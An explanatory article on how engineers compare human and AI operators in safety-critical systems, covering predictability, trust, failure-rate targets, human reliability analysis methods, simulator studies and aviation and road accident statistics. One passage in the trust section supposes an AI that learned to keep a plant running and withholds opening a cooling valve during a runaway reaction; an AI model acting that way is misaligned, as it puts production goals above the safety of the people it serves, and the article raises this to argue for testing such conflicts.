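# Predictability and Trust of Humans Compared with AI in Safety-Critical Systems

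## What it means for a person or a machine to be predictable and trustworthy

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner, reactor, car or hospital infusion pump, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. People have traditionally carried out or supervised most of the work in such systems, and engineers have spent decades studying how often those people make mistakes. Artificial intelligence (AI), usually a model that has learned its behaviour from data, can now do some of that work. Engineers therefore have to compare two very different kinds of *operator*, which here means either the person who carries out or supervises a task or an AI standing in for that person.

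Suppose the temperature in a chemical plant's reactor starts to climb, an alarm sounds, and someone has a few minutes to open a cooling valve before the vessel bursts. The company could leave the response to the shift worker in the control room or give it to an AI model that reads the same instruments. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, engineers typically assume that the operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, all regularly reviewed, 1 time in 100 may be achievable. These figures are *human error probabilities*, estimates of how often a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. They give the company a *human benchmark* against which to compare the AI.

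Suppose tests suggest that the AI fails 1 time in 200. The engineers would still want to know which alarms the AI gets wrong and whether the tests covered the plant's *operating conditions*, the range of situations for which the company has approved and tested the system.

### Four meanings of predictability

People call an operator predictable for at least four reasons. The most familiar is a known *failure rate*, which is how often the operator fails per hour, per mile or per demand (an occasion that calls for a response). If an operator fails on 1 alarm in 100, the company can expect about 100 failures in 10,000 alarms and plan for them, even though it can't tell whether the operator will fail on the next one.

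*Repeatability* is the degree to which an operator responds the same way each time a situation recurs. In a plant with 100 equally common types of alarm, a rigid operator might handle 99 types correctly every time and one type wrongly every time, while an erratic operator has a 1-in-100 chance of mishandling any alarm. Their failure rates are identical, but a second attempt helps only the erratic operator, who will get both attempts wrong 1 time in 10,000 if the slips are independent, because the rigid operator repeats the same mistake. However, an engineer can find the rigid operator's mistake in testing and design around it, which isn't possible with a random slip.

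*Foreseeability* is how well an observer can tell in advance whether the operator will succeed in a particular case. Suppose a company's plants produce 10,000 alarms. Operator A fails on 100 of them, all among the 500 alarms in which anyone in the control room can see that two temperature sensors disagree. Operator B fails on only 10, but nothing visible distinguishes those 10 from the rest. The plants also have an automatic shutdown that works 99 times in 100 and is expensive to use. With Operator A, the company can send the 500 alarms with disagreeing sensors to the shutdown, which will fail on about 5 of them, and leave the other 9,500 to A. With Operator B, the company can't tell which alarms to send, and sending 500 at random would increase failures because the shutdown fails more often than B does. The company would therefore have about 5 failures with A and 10 with B, even though A's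 own failure rate is ten times B's.

That result requires 500 shutdowns, and it depends on the assumptions. If more than 5 of A's 100 failures fell outside the marked group, B would be the better choice.

*Self-knowledge* is how well an operator's stated confidence tracks its successes and failures. If B reports 99.9% confidence on every alarm, the reports match B's success rate exactly, but the company can't use them to tell which alarms B is more likely to get wrong. If B instead reports doubt on 20 alarms that include all 10 of its failures, the company can send those 20 to the shutdown and expect about 0.2 failures instead of 10, even though no observer could have picked out the cases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "predictability" only in this sense and measure consistency separately.

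### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will perform as needed when one is exposed to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on another's output or leaving a task to it. Either can exist without the other. A shift worker who distrusts the alarm panel may still rely on it when there is no other source of information, and a manager may trust an AI model but never use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party. People can therefore trust an operator who does not deserve it or refuse to trust one who does. Researchers use the term *calibrated trust* when the attitude matches how reliable the trusted party is in the given situation.

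Trusting people means relying on both their competence and their willingness to use it. A skilled shift worker may know which valve to open but leave it shut because stopping the reaction would hurt the month's production figures. A conscientious trainee may open the wrong valve. More training would help the trainee, but it would not make the skilled worker more willing to stop the reaction.

AI models raise a similar problem. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hosawi and Stone, 2025) lists a system's performance and purpose among the factors that shape trust, including how well that purpose fits the operator's goals. A model that had learned to keep the plant running could be skilled enough to recognise a runaway reaction and still hold off opening the valve. Testers would miss this unless they included cases in which safety and production conflict.

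Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. Annette Baier argues that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies on something, such as an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for its actions, so it lacks the goodwill and commitment that trust requires. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) similarly argues that AI cannot be trusted because it lacks the right motives.

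Kelp and Simion (2024) defend the opposite view in *Trustworthy AI*. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) summarises their view as follows: being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and an artefact's functions give it obligations. Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the argument continues.

Trust here means only an expectation about performance, which is close to what philosophers call a risk-assessment view. Ryan accepts that AI can meet that standard but denies that meeting it amounts to trust. Engineers can mostly leave that question open, but Ryan's worry about responsibility also applies to the plant. A company that says it trusted its AI may draw attention away from the people who built the model and chose to install it.

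The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, beyond some threshold, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them. Safety engineers deliberately monitor and constrain operators a great deal. Interlocks, second checks and automatic shutdowns allow a company to rely on an operator it does not fully trust.

### What role the AI has

How much a company has to trust an AI depends on the job it gives the AI. Hosawi and Stone match each kind of AI to a human role. For example, a person collaborates with an advanced decision-support system but keeps a highly automated car in check. For safety purposes, three roles cover most cases.

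As an *adviser*, the AI recommends opening the valve and the shift worker decides. If the advice is wrong 1 time in 100 and the worker catches nine out of ten of those errors, bad advice leads to a wrong action 1 time in 1,000. As a *component under supervision*, the AI opens the valve itself while a person or an independent device watches and can step in. The supervisor has to notice an error and reverse it before the vessel bursts, and a person who has watched a reliable machine for six hours may catch far fewer than nine in ten. As *sole operator*, the AI acts with no one to catch its errors, so each one is a failure of the whole response.

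The role also affects which kind of predictability matters most. An adviser that flags its doubtful cases may be more useful than one with a slightly lower failure rate, because a person is there to act on the flag. Supervisors need failures to be foreseeable so that they know when to watch most closely. A sole operator has no one to hand over to, so recognizing a doubtful case helps only if it can put the system into a safe state by itself. This is often possible with a reactor, which can be shut down, but harder with an aircraft at cruising altitude, which cannot simply stop.

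### How engineers set the target

Engineers commonly express risk as severity multiplied by probability, so the worse the outcome, the rarer it has to be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this to large aircraft by setting a probability limit for each class of failure. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload, should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour (one in 100,000) or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) for a "catastrophic" one, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the airplane. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that no such failure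 would be catastrophic.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flying hours worldwide, according to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine *Vertical*. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that makes four per 10 million hours. The goal for all systems together was to improve on that, to less than one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target assumes a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allows each a hundredth of that limit, or one per billion hours. Nobody could confirm that rate simply by waiting, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours.

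The FAA treats pilots differently and says that quantitative assessment of crew errors is "not currently considered feasible". Specialists instead check that a warning appears, and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If so, and if the workload is not excessive, the analysis counts the action as done. An AI system in the cockpit would presumably count as installed equipment, so the ceilings would apply to failure conditions it caused.

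Outside aviation, a common measure is the *safety integrity level* (SIL) from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. A SIL applies to one safety function, such as opening the cooling valve when the temperature passes a set point. IEC (1997) defines the levels on two separate scales. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives the same bands for the 2010 edition and divides the scales at one demand per year.

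| Level | Low demand (once a year or less): average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns are easy to confuse. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, which roughly accounts for the gap between them. King shows what goes wrong when analysts use the wrong one. A protective function fails dangerously once in 25 years on average, and technicians test it every year, so the chance that it is broken at any given moment is about 2%. Multiplying that chance by one demand every ten years gives one accident in 500 years. Multiplying it by 100 demands a year gives two accidents a year, which is impossible when the function breaks only once in 25 years.

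The reactor alarm belongs in the low-demand column if the temperature runs away once in ten years. By HSE's figures, the typical operator fails 1 time in 10, which is just short of SIL 1, and the best case of 1 in 100 is at the strict end of the SIL 1 band. If the company will accept a burst vessel once in 10,000 years, its protection may fail no more than 1 time in 1,000. A typical operator cuts the risk by a factor of 10, so an independent layer, such as an automatic shutdown, must cut it by another factor of 100. An AI that failed only 1 time in 1,000 could meet the target without that extra layer.

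It is harder to show that a system meets a target failure rate. The IEC accepts that engineers can use reliability prediction only for hardware, where they can estimate how often parts break. For systematic faults, such as mistakes in design or software, they have to use qualitative techniques and judgement. Similarly, the FAA accepts disciplined development and checking in place of exhaustive tests for complex systems, because testing every state may be impossible. An AI model's wrong answers come mostly from what it has learned, so they occur even when the hardware is new and working perfectly. Engineers therefore can't calculate a figure like 1 in 1,000 by adding up the failure rates of the model's components, and have to estimate it by observing the model's responses to a large number of alarms.

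## How engineers estimate the chance of human error

HSE's figure of 1 failure in 10 describes a typical operator in a well-designed system, regardless of who is on shift or what else is going wrong. To estimate the failure rate for a particular task, engineers use *human reliability analysis*, a family of methods for predicting how often people will fail and why.

Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, traces the field to a 1962 symposium at which Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and his colleagues spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mostly to make the assembly of nuclear weapons more reliable, and by 1975 Swain had adapted the technique to nuclear power. The final version appeared in 1983, four years after the Three Mile Island meltdown, in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability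 analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The handbook is also meant to help readers recognise equipment, procedures and plant policies that make errors likely. A 2009 review counted 39 methods, and many of the newer ones use features that THERP introduced.

### From a task to a probability

An analyst studying the chemical plant's alarm would first define the task and what counts as failure, for example "the worker does not open the cooling valve within five minutes of the alarm". The analyst would then look for ways the worker could fail. The worker might do nothing, either because they missed the alarm or because they blamed a faulty sensor. They might also understand the danger but open the wrong valve.

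Next, the analyst assigns a base probability, the chance of failure under ordinary conditions, and adjusts it for *performance-shaping factors*, circumstances that make people do better or worse than usual, such as time pressure, fatigue or a badly labelled panel. The resulting human error probability goes into the plant's *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that combines the chances of equipment and people failing to estimate how often an accident will happen. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes in detail how to do this with THERP.

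Much of the work is judgement. Boring notes that analysts have no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, and that methods use between one and 50 performance-shaping factors. Serious reactor accidents are also rare, so there is little data on how people behave in them, and analysts often have to rely on expert opinion.

### A worked example

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), a simplified method derived from THERP. It has two base probabilities of error, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, from interpreting instruments to simply deciding to act, while "action" means something like pressing a button or turning a dial. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both unless they can justify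 leaving one out.

The analyst then considers eight performance-shaping factors:

- available time, compared with the time the task requires
- stress
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- the design of controls and displays
- fitness for duty, which includes fatigue, illness and boredom
- work processes, such as communication and supervision

Most factors, according to Boring and Blackman, have levels for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and some also have a level for better-than-normal performance. Each level has a multiplier, and most of the multipliers trace back to THERP. A multiplier of 1 leaves the estimate alone, and the analyst uses 1 for any factor that doesn't clearly affect the task. If *P*₀ is the base probability and *M* is the product of the eight multipliers, the estimate is

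*P* = *P*₀ × *M*

Suppose the plant's alarm sounds while a trainee with three months' experience is on shift. Several other alarms are sounding and two temperature sensors disagree. The analyst chooses high stress (×2), high complexity (×5) and little training (×10), so *M* is 100 and the chance of a wrong diagnosis comes out at 0.01 × 100 = 1. That would mean certain failure, although people do sometimes succeed in such conditions. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

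*P* = *P*₀*M* / (*P*₀(*M* − 1) + 1)

For the trainee this gives 1 / 1.99, or about 0.50. In effect, the correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base probability of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 100 makes them 100 to 99, so failure is slightly more likely than success. The corrected probability stays below 1 however large *M* becomes.

| Conditions | *M* | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
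|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.01 |
| High stress | 2 | 0.02 |
| High stress, little training | 20 | 0.20 |
| High stress, little training, high complexity | 100 | 0.50 (1 before correction) |

The method's 2005 manual applies the correction whenever three or more factors are adverse, whereas Whaley and colleagues call for it when the uncorrected result would be greater than 1. The trainee's case has three adverse factors and an uncorrected result of exactly 1, so, read literally, the manual's rule gives 0.50 and Whaley and colleagues' rule gives 1.

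Deciding which factors to count is a bigger problem. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice, which can happen when a situation seems complex only to someone with little training. In their example, if an experienced worker would find the alarms easy to interpret, the analyst should drop the multiplier for complexity, which lowers the estimated chance of error from 0.50 to 0.20.

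Finally, engineers add the chance of a slip in carrying out the action, here 0.001, and subtract the small chance that both errors occur. The total is about 0.011 in ordinary conditions and 0.503 for the trainee.

We can now put these totals into the risk model. As before, we assume that the temperature runs away once in ten years and that an independent automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100. With a worker in ordinary conditions, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.011 × 0.01 times a year, or about once in 90,000 years. If every alarm occurred under the trainee's conditions, the vessel would burst about once in 2,000 years, five times as often as the company's target of once in 10,000 years.

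If 1 alarm in 20 happens in the trainee's conditions and the rest in ordinary ones, the average human error probability is about 0.036, and the vessel bursts about once in 28,000 years. Roughly 70% of that risk comes from the 5% of alarms in the trainee's conditions. The company would gain more from never leaving a trainee alone on shift than from making experienced workers slightly more reliable.

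SPAR-H also has a suggested minimum of 0.00001 for any single human error probability. Whaley and colleagues explain this minimum using the example of heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An error estimate near one in a million would be hard to believe, because events too unlikely for the analyst to have considered, such as heart attacks, would make up much of the real risk. For actions after an accident has begun, they expect probabilities between 0.1 and 0.0001.

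These figures don't forecast how a particular person will perform. Whaley and colleagues note that analysts can't predict which individual will face the situation, and that everyone handles stress a little differently. They recommend basing the time needed for a diagnosis on the average operator. The 0.50 therefore describes trainees in general under those conditions, and a particular trainee may be much better or worse.

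### Tests against real crews

Two large studies have compared such estimates with what people did. The first, the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, came out in 2014 ("HRA" is human reliability analysis). Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through accident scenarios in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to estimate the chance of failure on 15 tasks. Researchers analysed the crews' performance without knowing the predictions, and those who reviewed the predictions did not yet know the crews' results.

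One type of accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor's water to make steam. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. In the harder version, the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak had also failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task as defined. One team of analysts had estimated the chance of failure at 0.02, but the observed rate was 25 times higher. Another team estimated a 0.025 chance of failure for a different task that every crew failed.

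The analysts also disagreed. After the NRC set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the rest still differed by a factor of about 10 in the accidents with a loss of feedwater, and by up to about 100 in those with a burst tube. Many methods underestimated the chance of error on the hardest tasks. No method's estimates were consistently high or low, which undermines the common assumption that some methods reliably err on the safe side.

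The team that predicted 0.02 assumed that crews no longer needed to diagnose anything once they began following the emergency procedures. Their method, like SPAR-H, adds the chance of a wrong diagnosis to the chance of a slip in acting, so omitting diagnosis left most of the difficulty out of the estimate. In the simulator, crews had to keep interpreting the plant's behaviour as they worked through the procedures. Their responses also varied widely, whereas most methods assume a single representative crew.

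Seeing how the crews performed seems to have helped at least one team. The team used ATHEANA, a method that relies on expert judgement about the situations that lead people into error. Most of its estimates for the burst-tube accidents matched the crews' results poorly. The team adjusted its analysis after seeing those results, and its estimates for the feedwater accidents were very close. NRC cautions, however, that a less qualified panel of experts might not have done as well.

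The number of crews limits what the simulator results can show. When none of 14 crews fails a task, the study's 90% range for the true failure rate runs from about 0.01% to 13%. The experiment could therefore show that an estimate of 2% was far too low for a task that half the crews failed, but it couldn't confirm that an easy task has a failure rate of 0.1%.

In the first study, a single team used each method, with one exception, so the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the differences. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) assigned two or three teams to each of four methods, nine teams in all. These teams could also visit the American plant being studied, watch a crew train and interview instructors. Four crews then faced three accidents in the plant's own simulator.

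All four crews failed the hardest task, which was to stop the main coolant pumps and start a different pump before time ran out. They were too late in reaching the procedure that contained the instruction they needed. They had trained for the two failures involved only as part of a power cut, so they did not expect both failures to happen together in any other situation. Three crews missed the time limit on the next hardest task, and none failed the other two tasks for which the study has results.

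For most tasks, the nine teams' estimates spanned a factor of 10 to 30. The spread was widest, at a factor of about 1,000, for a standard burst tube, even though every team correctly judged it the easiest task. Estimates from teams using the same method were mostly within a factor of 10 of one another. The two SPAR-H teams agreed with each other less than teams sharing another method did, and one gave similar estimates for tasks of very different difficulty.

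Forester and colleagues also found teams that reached similar totals but disagreed about whether the danger lay in diagnosis or in action. A company might therefore buy better displays or redesign the valve handle, depending on which analysis it used.

Disagreement by a factor of 10 is large because each safety integrity level is only one factor of 10 wide. If another team analysed the chemical plant, its estimate for ordinary conditions could easily be 0.004 or 0.03 instead of 0.011. An AI failure rate of 1 in 200 (0.005) lies inside that range, so the company couldn't conclude from the estimates alone that the AI is more reliable than the worker. In the trainee's conditions a factor of 10 matters less, since even a failure rate of 0.05 would be ten times the AI's, provided that the AI's rate stays at 0.005 in those conditions.

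### What IDHEAS changed

The NRC developed a new family of methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), partly to reduce this variability. Its commissioners had also asked in 2006 for either a single method or guidance on when to use each one, and analysts were increasingly working on situations that the older methods did not cover, such as the use of portable emergency equipment. The NRC published the version for everyday use in 2022 as *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

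IDHEAS-ECA has five mental functions: detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and coordinating with other teams. SPAR-H has only diagnosis and action. The analyst using IDHEAS-ECA identifies which functions could fail in each critical part of the task. This makes it harder to overlook the thinking that crews do while they follow a procedure. Overlooking that thinking was the mistake behind the estimate of 0.02.

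The number of performance-shaping factors rises from eight to 20. Three of them (how familiar the situation is, how good the available information is, and how complex the task is) determine the base probabilities, and most of the others adjust those probabilities. The analyst accounts for time separately, by estimating a range for the time available and another for the time required, then calculating how likely the crew is to run out of time. This replaces choosing a level such as "barely adequate". For the trainee, the separate calculation would distinguish the chance of misreading the alarms from the chance of reading them correctly but too slowly.

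In the first study, the NRC found that methods that described in more detail how crews might fail did not necessarily produce probabilities closer to the results, partly because analysts had no reliable way to turn those descriptions into numbers.

### Could the same method work for AI?

A company can define the task and what counts as failure in the same way for an AI model as for a person. The risk model can also stay the same, because it needs only a probability of failure at the step where a person or an AI must open the valve. If the AI advises a person who makes the final decision, the analyst can still use SPAR-H or IDHEAS for that person.

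The base probabilities and multipliers come from data and expert opinion about people, so they do not carry over to AI. Factors such as fatigue and months of experience have no clear equivalent in a model, and an AI may be sensitive to conditions that a person would hardly notice, such as a change in the format of the sensor data. Analysts can use their own experience to imagine how a tired or confused worker might go wrong, which is much harder to do for a model.

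On the other hand, a company can measure an AI's response to different conditions directly, by running the model on thousands of simulated alarms. Suppose the model fails on 50 of 10,000 ordinary alarms, a rate of 0.005. It fails 8 times as often when two sensors disagree, and 3 times as often when the data arrive in an unfamiliar format. If the factors multiply as they do in SPAR-H, the model should fail on about 12% of alarms that combine both problems. The engineers have no particular reason to expect an AI to follow that rule, so they should test the combination as well. They could run thousands of these alarms in an afternoon, whereas the Halden researchers had only 14 crews to test.

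Such tests would also measure the exact model that the company plans to install, while a human error probability describes a group of people. But the company would have to measure failure rates again for each new version of the model, which may be better on average but worse when sensors disagree. Analysts can still use multipliers for human error that date from 1983 because human abilities change little from one decade to the next.

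The reasoning behind SPAR-H's minimum applies to AI too. If the computer that runs the model is out of service for one hour in 10,000, the chance that the valve stays shut cannot be much below 0.0001, however well the model reads the alarms.

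## When human variation causes accidents and when it prevents them

The crews in the Halden simulator responded to the same accident in widely different ways. Some engineers see such variation as a defect and a reason to give more work to machines. Others argue that complex systems stay safe because people vary what they do to suit the situation.

### The case for reducing variation

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide errors of judgement into two parts. *Bias* is the average error, which appears when people tend to miss in the same direction. *Noise* is unwanted variation among judgements that ought to agree. If we square each person's error and take the average, then

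mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the chemical plant's vessel will burst in 10 minutes. If every worker estimates 13 minutes, the bias is 3, the noise is 0 and the mean squared error is 9. If half of them say 7 and half say 13, the bias is 0, the noise is 3 and the mean squared error is still 9. The company could correct the first group by telling everyone to subtract three minutes, but no such instruction would help the second.

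A company can measure noise without knowing the right answer by giving the same case to several people. Two of the book's authors did this at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. The summary site Readingraphics illustrates the 55% with two underwriters' quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by 55% of their average. When 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

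The audit measured disagreement among underwriters, so it doesn't show which of them were wrong. Insurance also isn't safety-critical, but safety experts disagree too. The teams of analysts gave estimates for the same task that differed by a factor of 10 or more.

The same person's performance also varies from hour to hour. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid gave 40 people a computer test of hand-eye coordination, once while they stayed awake for 28 hours and once while they drank alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, participants performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours, their performance was about as bad as at 0.10%. A worker who gets up at 7 a.m. and takes a night shift has been awake for 17 hours by midnight.

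A fixed formula doesn't have this problem, because the same inputs always produce the same output. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions from statistical formulas or other mechanical rules. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

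Formulas have done less well in diagnosis, where a consistent rule can leave out something that a doctor notices. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015), which covered 31 studies of 13 medical conditions, concludes that such rules are rarely better than doctors' judgement. The rule missed a smaller share of diagnoses than the doctors in only 2 of the 46 comparisons, and in both it wrongly classified more healthy people as ill.

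Airlines can make pilots' judgement more uniform through checklists and standard procedures, though they cannot replace it with a formula. According to OGHFA's *Human Factors Strategy*, part of a guide for aircraft operators, the main goal of human factors work in aviation is to standardise behaviour to make the whole system more predictable.

### The case for letting people adapt

Standardisation works only if someone has foreseen the situation and written down what to do. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) draw on two approaches to safety described by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. In the traditional approach, which he calls *Safety-I*, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and variation in human performance is a threat. His alternative, *Safety-II*, defines safety as having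 as many things as possible go right. On this view, procedures are always incomplete, and work usually goes well partly because people keep adjusting it to the conditions. Holbrook and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary.

The psychologist James Reason made a similar point in *The Human Contribution* (2008), which covers both the unsafe acts that lead to accidents and what he calls "heroic recoveries".

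Pilots often depart from plans. Many large airports publish arrival routes that set the path and altitudes for descending aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet of the required altitudes and one mile of the route. They caution that the analysis doesn't show why the other flights deviated. Some pilots may have been avoiding storms, for example.

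A 2013 report by a working group of the FAA and the airline industry draws on 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers recorded the crew's work. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned it and entered it into the flight computer. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of all flights, and crews had to deal with an equipment malfunction on 20% of all flights, usually with a checklist.

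The FAA group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, which are serious events that fall short of an accident. Malfunctions played a part in more than half of the major incidents but in only 15% of the accidents, or about four. The group took this as a sign that crews often stop a malfunction from becoming an accident. The numbers are small, and the group chose events that involved control of the flight path, so the percentages do not apply to aviation as a whole. More than 60% of the accidents also involved a mistake in flying the aircraft by hand, which is evidence that human variation can cause accidents too.

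The group also found that crews who followed the standard procedures for checking the autopilot still experienced *mode confusion*, in which pilots lose track of what the autopilot is set to do. Crews who avoided it had thought ahead about what each setting would do and had discussed it in more depth than the procedures required.

### Two flights that did not go as planned

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The captain had already left the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), so two copilots were at the controls.

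French investigators found that neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Neither had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Within a minute, their inputs had taken the aircraft outside the range in which it could fly safely. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recognise the stall. The descent into the Atlantic took about four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and all 228 people on board died.

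On 4 November 2010, Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. *Inflight engine failure*, by Australia's accident investigators (ATSB), describes two loud bangs as the Airbus A380 climbed through 7,000 feet. A badly made oil pipe had cracked and started a fire, and a turbine disc in one engine had burst. Pieces of the disc went through the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring, according to Lacagnina's *Uncontained Failure* (2013). ATSB's *Formal Safety Recommendations* (2022) states that the damage exceeded what the safety analysis for this kind of engine failure had modelled. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through checklists for the many systems that had failed, then landed safely back in Singapore.

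In one respect, the Air France accident supports the case for standardisation, because a suitable procedure existed and the crew never called for it. The Qantas crew instead had too many checklists, each written for a separate failure. The FAA group lists the Qantas flight among the rare cases in which crews had to rely on their own knowledge, skill and experience.

The crews' circumstances also differed. The Qantas aircraft remained controllable, which gave its pilots time to think, whereas the Air France copilots had less than a minute before they were in serious trouble. The Qantas flight also had five pilots, listed in *Qantas Flight 32* (Sullivan, 2010) as the usual captain and first officer, a second officer, a captain who was training to assess other captains, and a supervisor for that training. We can't tell from these two flights how a typical crew would have coped with either emergency.

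### What accident records leave out

Analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. Holbrook and colleagues note that people have used this figure to argue for reducing or eliminating the pilot's role. When Uber was planning air taxis, for example, it identified pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

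Suppose temperatures run away in chemical reactors 1,000 times, and workers fail at HSE's best-case rate of 1 in 100. They open the valve in time in 990 cases, and 10 vessels burst. Investigators attribute all 10 accidents to human error. If companies then replace the workers with an AI that fails 1 time in 20, 50 vessels will burst, and none of the accidents will involve a worker's error. If the AI fails 1 time in 200, only 5 will burst. Companies can't tell from the original 10 accidents alone which result to expect. They also need to know about the 990 successes and how the AI would have handled the same 1,000 cases.

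*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) presents a NASA team's estimate of how often pilots intervene successfully for every accident. The article appeared in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union that campaigns against smaller crews. Between 2007 and 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident. If pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights, they intervene about 126,000 times per accident. The team's headline figure is more than 157,000 interventions for every accident to which human error contributed, which is consistent with human error contributing to 80% of accidents.

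Most of those interventions probably did not prevent an accident, since many malfunctions are minor. If 1 in 1,000 did, pilots would have prevented about 157 accidents for each one that human error contributed to. If 1 in a million did, they would have prevented about one for every six that human error contributed to. The NASA team did not estimate this fraction. Even a good estimate would compare pilots with an empty cockpit, not with an AI, which could presumably handle some of the malfunctions.

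Better records would help. According to Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, American Airlines and Southwest Airlines have teams dedicated to programmes that collect such data. The university's researchers are developing a language model to search accident reports for signs that crews adapted well, although those reports leave out the flights on which nothing went wrong.

### Are 94% of car crashes due to human error?

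The best-known figure of this kind comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). From 2005 to 2007 its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, a sample that stood for about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) gives the results:

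| Critical reason assigned to | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver | 94% |
| Vehicle | 2% |
| Environment, such as a slippery road | 2% |
| Unknown | 2% |

NHTSA warned that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain of events and that readers should not interpret it as the cause of the crash. A driver who brakes too late at a badly designed junction would probably count towards the 94%, and the junction would not appear in the table. The researchers also checked mainly the outside of the car for faults, so they may have missed some internal ones.

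The US Department of Transportation and state agencies later turned the finding into the claim that 94% of serious crashes happen "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* describes this change. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, called the continued use of the figure "dangerous". She argued that it relieves everyone except drivers of responsibility for safety. NHTSA, which had repeated the claim on its website, said it would change the wording.

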